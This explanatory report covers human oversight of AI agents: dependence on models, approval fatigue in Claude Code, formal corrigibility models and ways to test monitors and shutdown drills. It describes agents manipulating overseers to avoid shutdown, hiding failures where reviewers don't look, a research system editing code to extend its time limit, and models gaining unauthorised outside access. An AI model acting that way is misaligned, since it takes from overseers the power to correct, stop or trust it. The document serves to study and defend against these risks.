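OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is the best-known attempt to take an AI model away from people who relied on it. The company removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and brought it back for paying subscribers after they objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw the model again, and it did so on 13 February.

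By then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model, and that it had since improved the personality and creative abilities of the replacements. The withdrawal that had failed in August succeeded in February, after OpenAI had made the change easier for users.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human (2026)* analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to it, which is a different obstacle to retiring it than practical disruption. Other users had learned the model's quirks and built working routines around its particular outputs, and one called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a larger set of posts and found that users also discussed notice periods, the pace of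 retirement and whether the replacements were ready. People who post in a campaign aren't typical users, so neither study shows how common such dependence was.

Users created much of this dependence by building their work around one model. OpenAI added to it by giving the model a style that people liked and then removing the model without notice. These accounts contain no evidence that GPT-4o tried to make itself indispensable. Most of the practical complaints were about losing something useful, and users had other models to turn to. The withdrawal was commercial, and a company that believed the model was dangerous might have refused to restore it in August.

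Even the second withdrawal was partial, because GPT-4o remained available through OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were making their own substitutes. OpenAI has also made later withdrawals less disruptive for organisations by offering temporary access to selected older models to customers whose work relies on them (OpenAI, *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*).

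Anthropic's response to a government order in June 2026 showed that a developer can withdraw a leading model quickly. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from that model and from Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was a version with fewer safeguards, used by a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. As Perez describes, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages and was fully restored on 1 July.

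The stop worked, but it affected too many people because the developer had no narrower one. The stop is only weak evidence that a developer could withdraw a model that firms depend on, because the public had little time in three days to rebuild their work around Fable 5.

Dependence can also come from a lack of expertise. Airlines don't build their own aircraft, but they employ engineers and monitor flight data, so they can challenge a manufacturer's account of a fault. Perez argues that a bank or hospital can't challenge the provider of its AI model in this way, because it can't inspect the model. Even if the agent does nothing, the provider causes this dependence by controlling access, and the customer adds to it by using the model for essential work without an alternative.

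### Lost benefits and harm below the baseline

Whether a firm is harmed by switching off a useful system depends on what it has to fall back on. This answers the obvious objection to caution, that every useful system is costly to remove. Suppose the wholesale firm's agent earns it 30 a month more than manual work used to. If the firm switches the agent off and goes back to manual work, it loses 30 a month but is no worse off than its baseline, the position it was in before it had the agent. Caution permits that loss, however large. If there is no manual work to go back to, wages go unpaid and the firm falls to −200, which is harm below the baseline.

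Some very useful things fail the test. Cutting off a hospital's electricity would leave patients far worse off than any reasonable baseline, so hospitals keep backup generators rather than do without electricity. When an agent fails the test, overseers should likewise try to build a fallback before they consider removing the agent.

The answer still depends on the choice of baseline, which the mathematics doesn't determine. If the firm defined the baseline as the outcome of the agent stopping today, every agent would pass, including one whose removal would bankrupt the firm.

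The firm's position before it had the agent is a better choice because it accounts for the loss of the old staff and their skills, but it becomes less suitable as the world changes. If customers now expect next-day delivery, which the old staff never offered, the firm could lose them by going back to the old methods. Caution would then fail even if the firm had kept all its old skills.

Updating the baseline every year would solve that problem, but it would let the outage cost build up over successive reviews. If each annual review accepts a cost up to 20 higher than the year before, the agent could pass ten reviews in a row while the cost rises from 5 to 205.

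Perez's alternative is a defined minimum of service for each sector, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. For the wholesale firm, it might mean paying wages, finishing deliveries already under way and taking orders by telephone. This minimum doesn't depend on the agent's performance, and a shutdown drill could test whether the firm can meet it. But the minimum is itself an indicator, and a firm could meet it and still expect to lose so much trade in an outage that no sensible manager would press the switch. The firm would therefore need an up-to-date estimate of what an outage would cost, made by someone other than the agent.

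## How overseers become unwilling to intervene

An overseer is unwilling to intervene when it has the grounds and the means to do so, but doesn't. This can happen even when its monitor is informative and its off-switch is easy to use. Leaving the agent on isn't always a sign of unwillingness, because sometimes an outage would do more harm than the agent, and sometimes the signals give no reason to act.

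Routine can wear down an overseer's attention without anyone intending it. An agent can also influence the overseer's decision through what it tells them or how it behaves towards them. A break and a shorter queue of requests would help a tired overseer, but a well-rested one might still give in to persuasion.

### Automation bias, approval fatigue and the irony of automation

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong. It can affect an overseer on the first request of the day, whereas approval fatigue builds up over many routine requests, until people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

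Suppose the wholesale firm's agent asks to order 40,000 umbrellas during a drought. A duty manager with automation bias finds the request odd but assumes that the agent knows something they don't, while a manager with approval fatigue doesn't notice that the request is odd.

Skill can fade along with attention. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and awareness of what is going on, which leaves them least prepared for the rare cases that most need a person. A manager who hasn't placed an order by hand for two years may no longer recognise when an order for umbrellas is too large.

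Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. A firm can still be better off with the more reliable agent. Suppose two agents each make 10,000 requests. If one in a hundred of the first agent's requests is dangerous and its overseer catches 17% of those, 83 dangerous requests get through. If one in a thousand of the second agent's requests is dangerous and its complacent overseer catches only 5%, 9 or 10 get through.

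The firm is safer with the better agent, but almost all of its safety now comes from the agent. If a faulty update made dangerous requests common again, the overseer would still catch only one in twenty until their habits changed.

### How people review a coding agent's work

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

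A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive. If only three requests in a hundred deserve a refusal, a perfect overseer would also approve 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they can still engage when asked about the direction of their work. But plans may also need changing more often than requests do, for reasons unrelated to danger.

Many users have arranged not to see permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission requests.

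An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers gives more direct evidence of poor scrutiny. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

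Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline was measured across different people and doesn't show how any one person's attention changed. The code wasn't theirs and they had little to lose, so they may have taken less care than they would at work. But even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, and fatigue can't explain most of those approvals. Automation bias, indifference to the task, or a failure to understand the command could.

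The duty manager at the wholesale firm receives two hundred requests a day and passes fifty by mid-morning. If overseers in the worked example of the chain from conduct to effect acted on 5% of flags instead of 80%, the gap between the shares of harmful and harmless acts stopped would shrink from 64.6 percentage points to 4.

Anthropic published these results to support its auto mode product, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. A classifier doesn't get tired, but it can have its own biases, like the judge models that mislabelled refusals when a correct label would lead to outcomes they were biased against. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Those reviewers would see fewer but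 more serious requests, which should reduce fatigue, but they would also get less practice.

With experience, some people may learn when to check on an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often during complex tasks. Fatigue alone would lead people to interrupt less. They may have shifted their attention from single commands to the progress of the whole task, which could be a better use of it.

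Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, looked at such habits more closely by interviewing 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched agents at work. They put more effort into setting limits beforehand, agreeing on a plan with the agent, and reviewing the result. In those reviews they relied on four shortcuts:

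- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they knew little about.

One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. They had read every line, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." A record of that review would show that they read the code, but not that they felt unqualified to judge it. Another developer also read and approved every line, because colleagues make decisions that depend on the developer knowing exactly how the code works. Having to answer other people's questions may keep a reviewer more attentive than an instruction to be careful.

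Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because agents produce more output than anyone can read. Their interviews don't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks, which made live monitoring less necessary. Developers who leave an agent running for days might watch it more closely, or they might have more output to skim.

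### When tired approvals become training signals

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a "potential" feedback loop that could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success, a model may learn to produce whatever tired people approve. Some steps in this loop have much stronger evidence than others.

| Step in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Long use of an agent weakens scrutiny | Fairly good: decades of research on automation, users' own reports, and the lower refusal rate late in Anthropic's test sessions |
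| Tired overseers approve plans that sound fluent and confident | Indirect: studies found that people mistake a chatbot's fluent style for accuracy |
| Developers train models on these approvals | Partial: training on human feedback is common, but the paper doesn't trace tired approvals of agents' actions into training |
| Models learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim | By analogy: users prefer and trust models that flatter them, and training on preferences can reward this |
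| Such plans weaken scrutiny further | Conjecture |

The loop also needs enough tired approvals to outweigh the attentive ones. Suppose a model can write candid plans, which mention risks, or smooth ones, which leave them out. Attentive overseers approve 80% of candid plans but only 60% of smooth ones, because they notice the omissions. Tired overseers approve 80% of candid plans and 95% of smooth ones. If a share t of the approvals and refusals comes from tired overseers, smooth plans have an approval rate of

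60% + 35% × t.

This exceeds 80% once t is above about 57%. When t is lower, training on the same feedback would favour candour. The numbers are invented, but they show why the loop is not inevitable and why a developer would need to know how carefully people were reading when they approved.

The paper answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for authority to act, often in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but experienced Claude Code users interrupted more often, which suggests that people do adapt to some extent.

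Another objection is that better alignment will make vigilant overseers unnecessary. The paper replies that training on people's preferences can't produce better alignment if those people are too worn down to judge what they are rating. It also points out that developers increasingly use feedback from AI systems, which it treats as another reason not to rely on human feedback to correct models. But this shift also weakens the proposed loop, because a tired person's approval has no effect on a model that isn't trained on it.

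Samir Passi co-wrote this paper, the interview study and *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the agreement among them about how oversight declines is weaker evidence than if three separate teams had written them.

In the account so far, the agent isn't trying to weaken anyone's judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also warns that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could hide its failures there. Such an agent could gain from wearing down the overseer's attention.

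### When an agent gains by discouraging shutdown

Soares and colleagues worked out when an agent would give something up to keep people from pressing its shutdown button. Their simplest agent has the two scores already described, one for its normal task and one for shutting down, but no correction to balance them. It chooses whatever gives the highest expected score.

Suppose running is worth 100 to the agent, shutting down is worth 20, and there is a 50% chance that the overseers will press the button. The agent can manipulate them, which reduces the value of running by 5 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%. Its expected scores are

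leaving them alone: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60, and

manipulating them: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5.

So the agent manipulates them. It does this without any special desire to survive, because shutting down simply scores less than carrying on.

Their Theorem 1 states that there is always some value of shutdown below which such an agent prefers to manipulate. The proof gives a formula for a sufficient threshold:

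threshold = (value of running after manipulating) − (original chance of no press) × (cost of manipulating) / (reduction in the chance of a press).

In this case it is 95 − 0.5 × 5 / 0.4 = 88.75.

Setting the value of shutdown too high causes the opposite problem. By Theorem 2, the agent will then give up some utility to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent unable to press the button itself might do harm deliberately to make its programmers press it. The table adds an action that also lowers utility by 5 but raises the chance of a press to 90%.

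| Value of shutdown | Leave overseers alone | Discourage a press | Provoke a press | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 | Discourage |
| 95 | 97.5 | 95 | 95 | Leave alone |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 | Leave alone |
| 110 | 105 | 96.5 | 108.5 | Provoke |

The agent does not manipulate its overseers as long as shutdown is worth between 88.75 and 101.25. That range narrows as manipulation gets easier. If each kind of manipulation lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5 instead of 5, the range is only about 98.9 to 100.1. Designers therefore have to set the shutdown value much more precisely for an agent that is good at influencing people than for one that is bad at it.

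The right value for shutdown can also change while the agent is running. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery. If running becomes worth 150 to the agent while shutdown stays at 100, leaving the overseers alone is worth 125, and discouraging them from pressing the shutdown button is worth 140.5.

Overseers who are hard to influence can remove an agent's incentive to manipulate them, even if the designers chose a poor value for shutdown. Suppose shutdown is worth 20 and manipulation could cut the chance of a press only from 50% to 48%. The agent would expect 0.52 × 95 + 0.48 × 20 = 59 from manipulating its overseers, less than the 60 it would expect from leaving them alone.

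### Manipulation by agents that are indifferent to shutdown

Soares and colleagues examined a correction that automatically adjusts the value of shutdown to compensate an agent for being shut down. An agent with this correction won't give up anything merely to change the chance that people press the shutdown button. But it can still gain by changing the circumstances in which they press it, because it judges each action by how well things would go if nobody pressed the button.

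Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails, and its overseers intend to press the button only after heads. If nobody presses it, the coin landed tails, so the agent expects 0. If the agent changed the overseers so that they never pressed the button, it would expect 5. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent has an incentive to alter people who would shut it down after what it regards as very good news. This is a serious flaw, because the agent would regard finding a way to cheat its own measure of success as very good news, and its overseers would have good reason to stop it.

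Carey and Everitt's Example 25 is a simpler case, in which an indifferent agent manipulates a human and then obeys every request. The human is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to carry on. They request shutdown exactly when they want it, unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they may fail to request it even when they want it. Manipulation also increases the agent's normal reward when no shutdown request arrives.

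An indifferent agent maximises that reward, so it manipulates. It then obeys the human, shutting down if asked and continuing if not. But sometimes a human who wants shutdown doesn't ask for it, and that human's utility is −4. The human's expected utility is −1/4, below the neutral baseline of 0. The improved design, causal indifference, chooses the same policy.

The designers removed the agent's motive to influence the shutdown request, but the agent still influences it as a side effect of pursuing its normal reward. In their proofs that indifferent agents are safe, Carey and Everitt assume that indifference keeps the human vigilant, but Example 25 shows that it may not. For instance, an agent rewarded for user satisfaction might learn to flatter the duty manager because this would raise its ratings. The flattery would also make the manager slower to believe that the agent had done something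 ruinous. Neither testing the off-switch nor looking for a motive to avoid shutdown would reveal the problem.

### Experiments on switching off and saying goodbye

The models above leave open how far a machine can change people's decisions in practice. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested this with a robot that objected to being switched off. Each of the 85 participants spent about ten minutes with the robot, planning a weekly schedule and playing a question-and-answer game. The robot behaved sociably with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others. At the end, each participant could choose to switch it off, and in two of the four conditions the robot objected.

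People were more likely to leave the robot on if it objected to being switched off. Those who had dealt with the task-focused robot and then heard it object hesitated longest. The researchers had expected the sociable robot to cause the longest hesitation. They suggest that the task-focused robot's emotional plea clashed with people's impression of it as machinelike. If that is right, an unexpected objection can make an overseer hesitate even if the agent doesn't have a charming personality.

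The result applies only partly to trained overseers. Nearly all the participants were students, they were not responsible for the robot, and leaving it on harmed nobody. The experiment therefore shows that an objection can influence an optional decision, but not that it stops people from preventing harm.

Earlier studies that Horstmann and colleagues review suggest that clear instructions can overcome such reluctance. In a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim, every participant gave the robot the maximum shock when the experimenter insisted, although many felt uncomfortable. In another study, everyone followed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer. An overseer with a firm rule about when to stop an agent might likewise feel bad about stopping it but do so anyway. The rule would help less if the overseer had to judge whether it applied.

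Commercial companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, sometimes discourage users from leaving a conversation. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play a user who exchanged a few messages with a companion chatbot and then said goodbye. The chatbots answered 37% of 1,200 goodbyes with one of six manipulative tactics, such as appealing to guilt or hinting at something the user would miss by leaving.

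The researchers then tested such replies in controlled chat experiments with 3,300 US adults. Manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the effect. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

The main result is about delay, since someone who stays to send an angry reply hasn't necessarily decided not to leave. The figure of 14 times is the largest effect, and its baseline is what people do after they have already said goodbye, which may be very little. For an overseer, a delay matters most when the agent can do irreversible damage in the meantime. Guilt appeals would probably work less well on a trained overseer, who has no friendship to protect and might take a plea from a stock-ordering agent as a sign that something was wrong.

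Appeals to curiosity are harder to deal with. In one hook that De Freitas and colleagues quote, the chatbot tells the user that it wants to say something before they go. An overseer about to stop the wholesale firm's agent might need to hear that kind of message if the agent knew that a lorry was carrying medicine that had to stay cold. If overseers were trained to ignore every last-minute message, they would miss useful warnings as well as manipulative ones.

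In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on many more people, running three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting them differently made them up to 27% more persuasive. These methods worked largely by getting the models to supply more information, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

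An opinion on a political issue is easier to change than a professional's decision to follow a shutdown rule, and an overseer may have records to check the agent's claims against. But overseers expect detailed information from an agent and are supposed to act on it. If dense, confident information persuades people, a misleading report could look very much like a good one. Overseers may also work with the same agent for years, far longer than any of these experiments lasted, and none of them shows whether familiarity makes people more or less resistant to persuasion.

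### Where honest advice ends and manipulation begins

An agent that says "if you stop me now, nobody will get paid on Friday" may be giving its overseer essential information. It may also be trying to keep itself running. To forbid manipulation but still allow advice, people need a way to tell the two apart, and researchers disagree about whether there is a neutral way to do so.

An agent can mislead its overseer using only true statements. Suppose the agent knows three facts that favour continuing and three that favour stopping, and each fact should double the odds in its direction. An overseer who starts undecided and hears all six should remain undecided. If the agent mentions only the three that favour continuing, the odds rise to 8 to 1, and the overseer becomes 89% confident that continuing is right.

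People also can't identify manipulation by its effect on the chance of a shutdown. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that takes extra care to ensure that a new subagent accepts correction. This rightly reassures the agent's programmers, who become less likely to press the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues don't offer their formal description of manipulation as a definition, because some manipulative actions don't fit it.

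Some alignment researchers argue that manipulation isn't a natural category. People often influence one another while sincerely trying to help, in ways an onlooker may call manipulative. An AI system could be open about everything it was doing, believe it was helping, and still lead people to outcomes they wouldn't now choose. Suppose someone asks it to help them live longer, and it converts them to a religion because belonging to a church would give them a support network. Whether this is education or manipulation seems to depend on who is judging.

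One reply is to judge the system by whether it selects its behaviour for the effect on the human, regardless of what it believes about its own motives. On this view, choosing words because they will change someone's mind is the central case that corrigibility should exclude, even if the system considers it helpful.

Critics respond that an assistant can't avoid choosing its effects on people. Even an honest report has to put some facts first and leave others out, and a goal such as "get the user's approval now" doesn't determine how else the report should affect the reader. Defenders answer that an assistant with such a goal takes the action with the highest expected approval, so it has no further choice to make and any other effects are unintended.

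This answer shows that the assistant isn't aiming at those effects, but it doesn't protect the person from them. In Example 25, the human ends up worse off than in the baseline even though the agent isn't trying to change the human's request. A definition based on the agent's aims would miss that case.

Another reply distinguishes what people ask for from what the agent does on its own initiative. An agent that disconnects its off-switch because a user asked it to is following instructions, but if the user asked only to be kept safe and the agent disconnected the switch to achieve that, it has resisted correction. The distinction works well for switches, where everyone can see what changed. It is less clear for the religious convert, because the agent has changed the person's ability to judge the agent's actions.

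Carey and Everitt avoid the question of intent by asking whether the human is still vigilant. They argue that this is easier to test because it requires neither access to the agent's internals nor assumptions about how it works. Under their standard, the warning about Friday's wages would be acceptable if the overseer still made the right decision, but a failure if it dissuaded them from a stop that was needed.

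Their standard has gaps. It would allow an agent to manipulate people into being vigilant if the agent did enough good to compensate. It also depends on what is really good for the human, which is often in dispute. Carey and Everitt say that ensuring vigilance rules out withholding information to avoid shutdown. The example of the overseer with the permanently green light suggests that it doesn't always, because that overseer counted as vigilant while stopping nothing.

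The lack of a universal standard of manipulation matters less for a single, well-defined decision. A firm can decide what its ordering agent should report when somebody is about to switch it off without first settling whether religious conversion is manipulation. It could ask whether the agent would have volunteered an equally important fact that favoured stopping. An agent that always mentions unpaid wages but never its own doubtful orders fails that test, whatever its intentions.

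The test isn't neutral, because people would still have to decide which facts were equally important, but it lets them decide before the agent can influence their judgement. They would also have to accept some errors. A strict rule might stop the agent from mentioning the lorry full of medicine, and a loose one would let it argue for its own continued operation every time.

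## Testing whether oversight still works

To test whether oversight constrains an agent, someone has to change something and see whether the agent's behavior changes too. Carey and Everitt formalize this idea in their definition of non-obstruction, which is based on what would happen if the human wanted something different.

A change of wishes alters what the human values and may also alter what they request. An agent is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after every one of them,

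E[U] ≥ E[U₀],

where U₀ is again the value the human would get if the agent shut down. The idea comes from Alex Turner, who suggested in 2020 that non-obstruction is the underlying reason people want AI systems to be corrigible.

An agent can produce good outcomes and still fail. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a chatbot manipulates people into requesting the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they request. Everyone gets what they wanted, so an auditor who looked only at outcomes would find no fault. But if someone came to care only about whether the chatbot obeys, their expected utility would be −1, because it would still invert every request, compared with 0 if it shut down.

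By Theorem 14, an agent is obedient and keeps the human vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of wishes that doesn't itself undermine vigilance. The forward direction follows from the argument for Proposition 6. New wishes change what the human requests but not how the agent responds to a request, so an obedient agent stays obedient. A vigilant human still requests shutdown whenever continuing looks worse, so on average the human does at least as well as under shutdown.

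For the other direction, Carey and Everitt look for wishes under which a given failure causes a very large loss. Suppose an agent ignores one shutdown request in a thousand. If someone always requests shutdown and loses 5,000 whenever the agent ignores the request, they lose 5 on average, whereas they would lose nothing if shutdown were reliable. If the agent failed less often, a larger loss would have the same effect. This is why the theorem requires obedience and vigilance with probability one.

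Non-obstruction only compares keeping an agent running with shutting it down, so an agent that a firm cannot do without still passes. The firm has to measure the cost of an outage separately.

A firm can test only a few of the wishes a manager might have. For example, a tester could tell the duty manager, and nobody else, that the firm no longer wants goods from a certain supplier. If the agent stops ordering from that supplier, the manager's wishes still affect what it does. Changing the agent's own instructions instead would not test the manager's influence.

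Testers also have to create situations in which an agent reaches its limits. Passi and Singh describe how the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research. When experiments ran over the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. If every experiment had finished on time, the limit would have appeared to work.

Other tests examine particular parts of the chain from conduct to effect.

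| Test | What the tester puts in | What the tester measures | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults for a monitor | Known harmful acts that can't take effect | Share that the monitor flags | The monitor detects faults of these kinds |
| Seeded faults for a reviewer | Faulty requests among sound ones | Refusals of each kind | The reviewer can tell them apart and is willing to object |
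| Review time | Requests of known difficulty | Time spent on each | The reviewer has time to read, and slows down for harder requests |
| Shutdown drill | An order to stop the agent | Time to stop, what keeps running, cost of the fallback | People can stop the agent, at a known cost |

### How much a perfect score proves

A seeded fault is an error that a tester plants to see whether a monitor or overseer catches it. Airports test security staff this way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. At the wholesale firm, a tester could plant a request for 40,000 umbrellas during a drought, after making sure no supplier would receive the order if the duty manager approved it.

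Suppose the firm plants 60 faults and its monitor catches them all. If the monitor's true miss rate is m, and it catches or misses each fault independently, the probability of a perfect score is

(1 − m)⁶⁰.

Setting this equal to 5% gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than about 5% of such faults. As a rule of thumb, a perfect score on n faults bounds the miss rate at roughly 3/n. To lower the bound to 1%, the monitor would have to catch 299 out of 299 faults. If it missed one of the original 60, the bound would rise to about 7.7%.

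The bound applies only to faults like those the tester planted. If one real fault in five is of some other kind, the monitor might miss all of those, and the bound on its overall miss rate becomes

0.8 × 4.9% + 0.2 × 100% ≈ 24%.

Near-copies among the faults also weaken the result. Suppose the 60 faults are ten versions each of six kinds, and the monitor either catches all ten versions of a kind or misses all ten. The tester has then learned about only six cases, and the same formula gives a bound of 39%.

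Collecting a large sample without swamping the overseer also takes time. A firm that plants one fault per working day needs about three months to plant 60, and the agent may have rebuilt the monitor by then. The firm could plant faults faster after each major repair, but people who see many faults in a short time may become unusually alert.

### Sensitivity and readiness to object

A reviewer who refuses everything catches every seeded fault. Testers therefore need to know how often the reviewer refuses sound requests as well. Signal-detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of how well a person tells the cases apart and another of how ready they are to object. If H is the share of faulty requests refused and F the share of sound requests refused, then

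sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F), and

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, while a higher c means more reluctance to object. The four reviewers below are invented.

| Reviewer | Faulty requests refused | Sound requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
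| Reluctant | 50% | 1.7% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Fussy | 95% | 60% | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Inattentive | 3% | 3% | 0 | 1.9 |

The fussy reviewer is the best of the four by catch rate alone. The reluctant one misses half the faults but can tell bad orders from good ones as well as the careful one can, so training in recognising bad orders would probably help little. This reviewer may be keeping quiet because every refusal delays a lorry and brings a complaint from the sales team. The firm should make it easier to refuse. The fussy reviewer needs better information, and the inattentive one may need a shorter queue.

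In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. This gives H, but not how often they refused harmless requests. If they did so as often as ordinary Claude Code users refuse requests (7% by one Anthropic figure, 3% by another), their d′ would be only about 0.4 or 0.8. This is a rough guess because the testers may have behaved differently from ordinary users, but it suggests that they had trouble telling dangerous commands from safe ones and weren't merely reluctant to object.

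The formulas assume that the reviewer's evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for sound and faulty requests. They also can't be used when a reviewer scores 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. In that case, testers need either a larger sample or a small correction to the counts.

How often testers plant faults can change the result. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching pictures for a target missed about 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. In later experiments, they found that rarity mainly made people less ready to report a target and had much less effect on their ability to tell whether one was there. A duty manager who sees a planted fault in every tenth request may therefore do well in the test but miss many faults in an ordinary week, when they are rarer. Planting faults regularly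 may also help by keeping reviewers readier to object to real ones.

### Review time and shutdown drills

Average review time is a poor guide to whether managers are reading the requests. Suppose a tester gives two managers ten simple requests, which an expert needs 20 seconds to judge, and two difficult ones, which take the expert five minutes. One manager spends 15 seconds on each simple request and four minutes on each difficult one. The other spends 52 seconds on each simple request and 55 on each difficult one. Both average 52.5 seconds, but only the first spends much longer on the difficult requests.

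A very short review time can prove that a review was inadequate, since nobody reads a four-page plan in three seconds. A long review time is much weaker evidence of a careful review, because the manager may have been doing something else. Testers learn more by comparing review times with how many seeded faults the manager catches. If a manager spends longer on difficult requests but catches no more faults in them, the extra time is doing little to improve the review.

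The same figures show whether an overseer has enough time to do the job. At 52.5 seconds each, two hundred requests a day take almost three hours. If half were difficult and took four minutes each, those alone would take nearly seven hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* criticises governance frameworks for saying what overseers must be able to do but little about whether they can realistically do it at each decision. A firm could address much of that criticism by timing its reviews.

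A shutdown drill should record separately how long people take to notice a problem, decide to act and stop the agent. OpenAI published such times for a real incident (linked in Rein 2026, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*). Its monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. Almost nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began, and a faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes. The times alone don't show whether the reviewer was investigating, seeking permission or waiting for someone with the right access.

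After the stop, the tester should look for anything the agent started that is still running, then measure what the fallback costs. A short drill can understate that cost. The wholesale firm might get through the first four hours at a cost of 5 because the agent had already booked that day's lorries, but by the third day the warehouse might have run out of stock and the cost reached 200. A drill on a quiet Tuesday is also a poor guide to the cost in the week before Christmas.

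Drills usually begin with an order to stop, so they don't test whether the overseer would have given that order. To test this, the firm could show the duty manager realistic signs of trouble without saying it's a drill, and have someone ready to prevent an unnecessary outage. The manager would then have to weigh the evidence against the disruption they expect from a shutdown, as in a real emergency.

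### When a test becomes another indicator

By Goodhart's law, each of these tests gets less reliable once people use it as a target. Developers can give a monitor a special rule for every fault the tester has planted before. Reviewers can leave requests open for a minute before approving them. A firm can schedule its drills for quiet mornings when its most experienced staff are on duty.

One safeguard is to keep introducing new kinds of fault and score them separately the first time they are tested. If the monitor catches 98% of familiar kinds and 60% of new ones, the 98% mostly reflects practice on the test, and the 60% is a better estimate of how well it would catch a fault nobody expected. Once a kind of fault has been tested, it counts as familiar.

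The agent under test shouldn't choose the faults, because it knows which ones its monitor can catch, and it shouldn't mark the results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that people should verify an agent's work by comparing the state of the world with what they asked for, instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. Rein recommends treating a potentially adversarial agent's transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted, and the systems that record and display them as security-critical. He adds that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence.

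It is harder to keep the agent from recognising a test and behaving well only for that reason. The wholesale firm's agent manages the servers, so it might notice that the umbrella order came from an unfamiliar account or that no supplier received it. The tester would need a separate route into the system and requests closely modelled on real ones. The firm can tell its staff that it plants faults without saying when.

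A search by Anthropic shows how hard it is to establish that no incidents were missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access and contained the fourth incident. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

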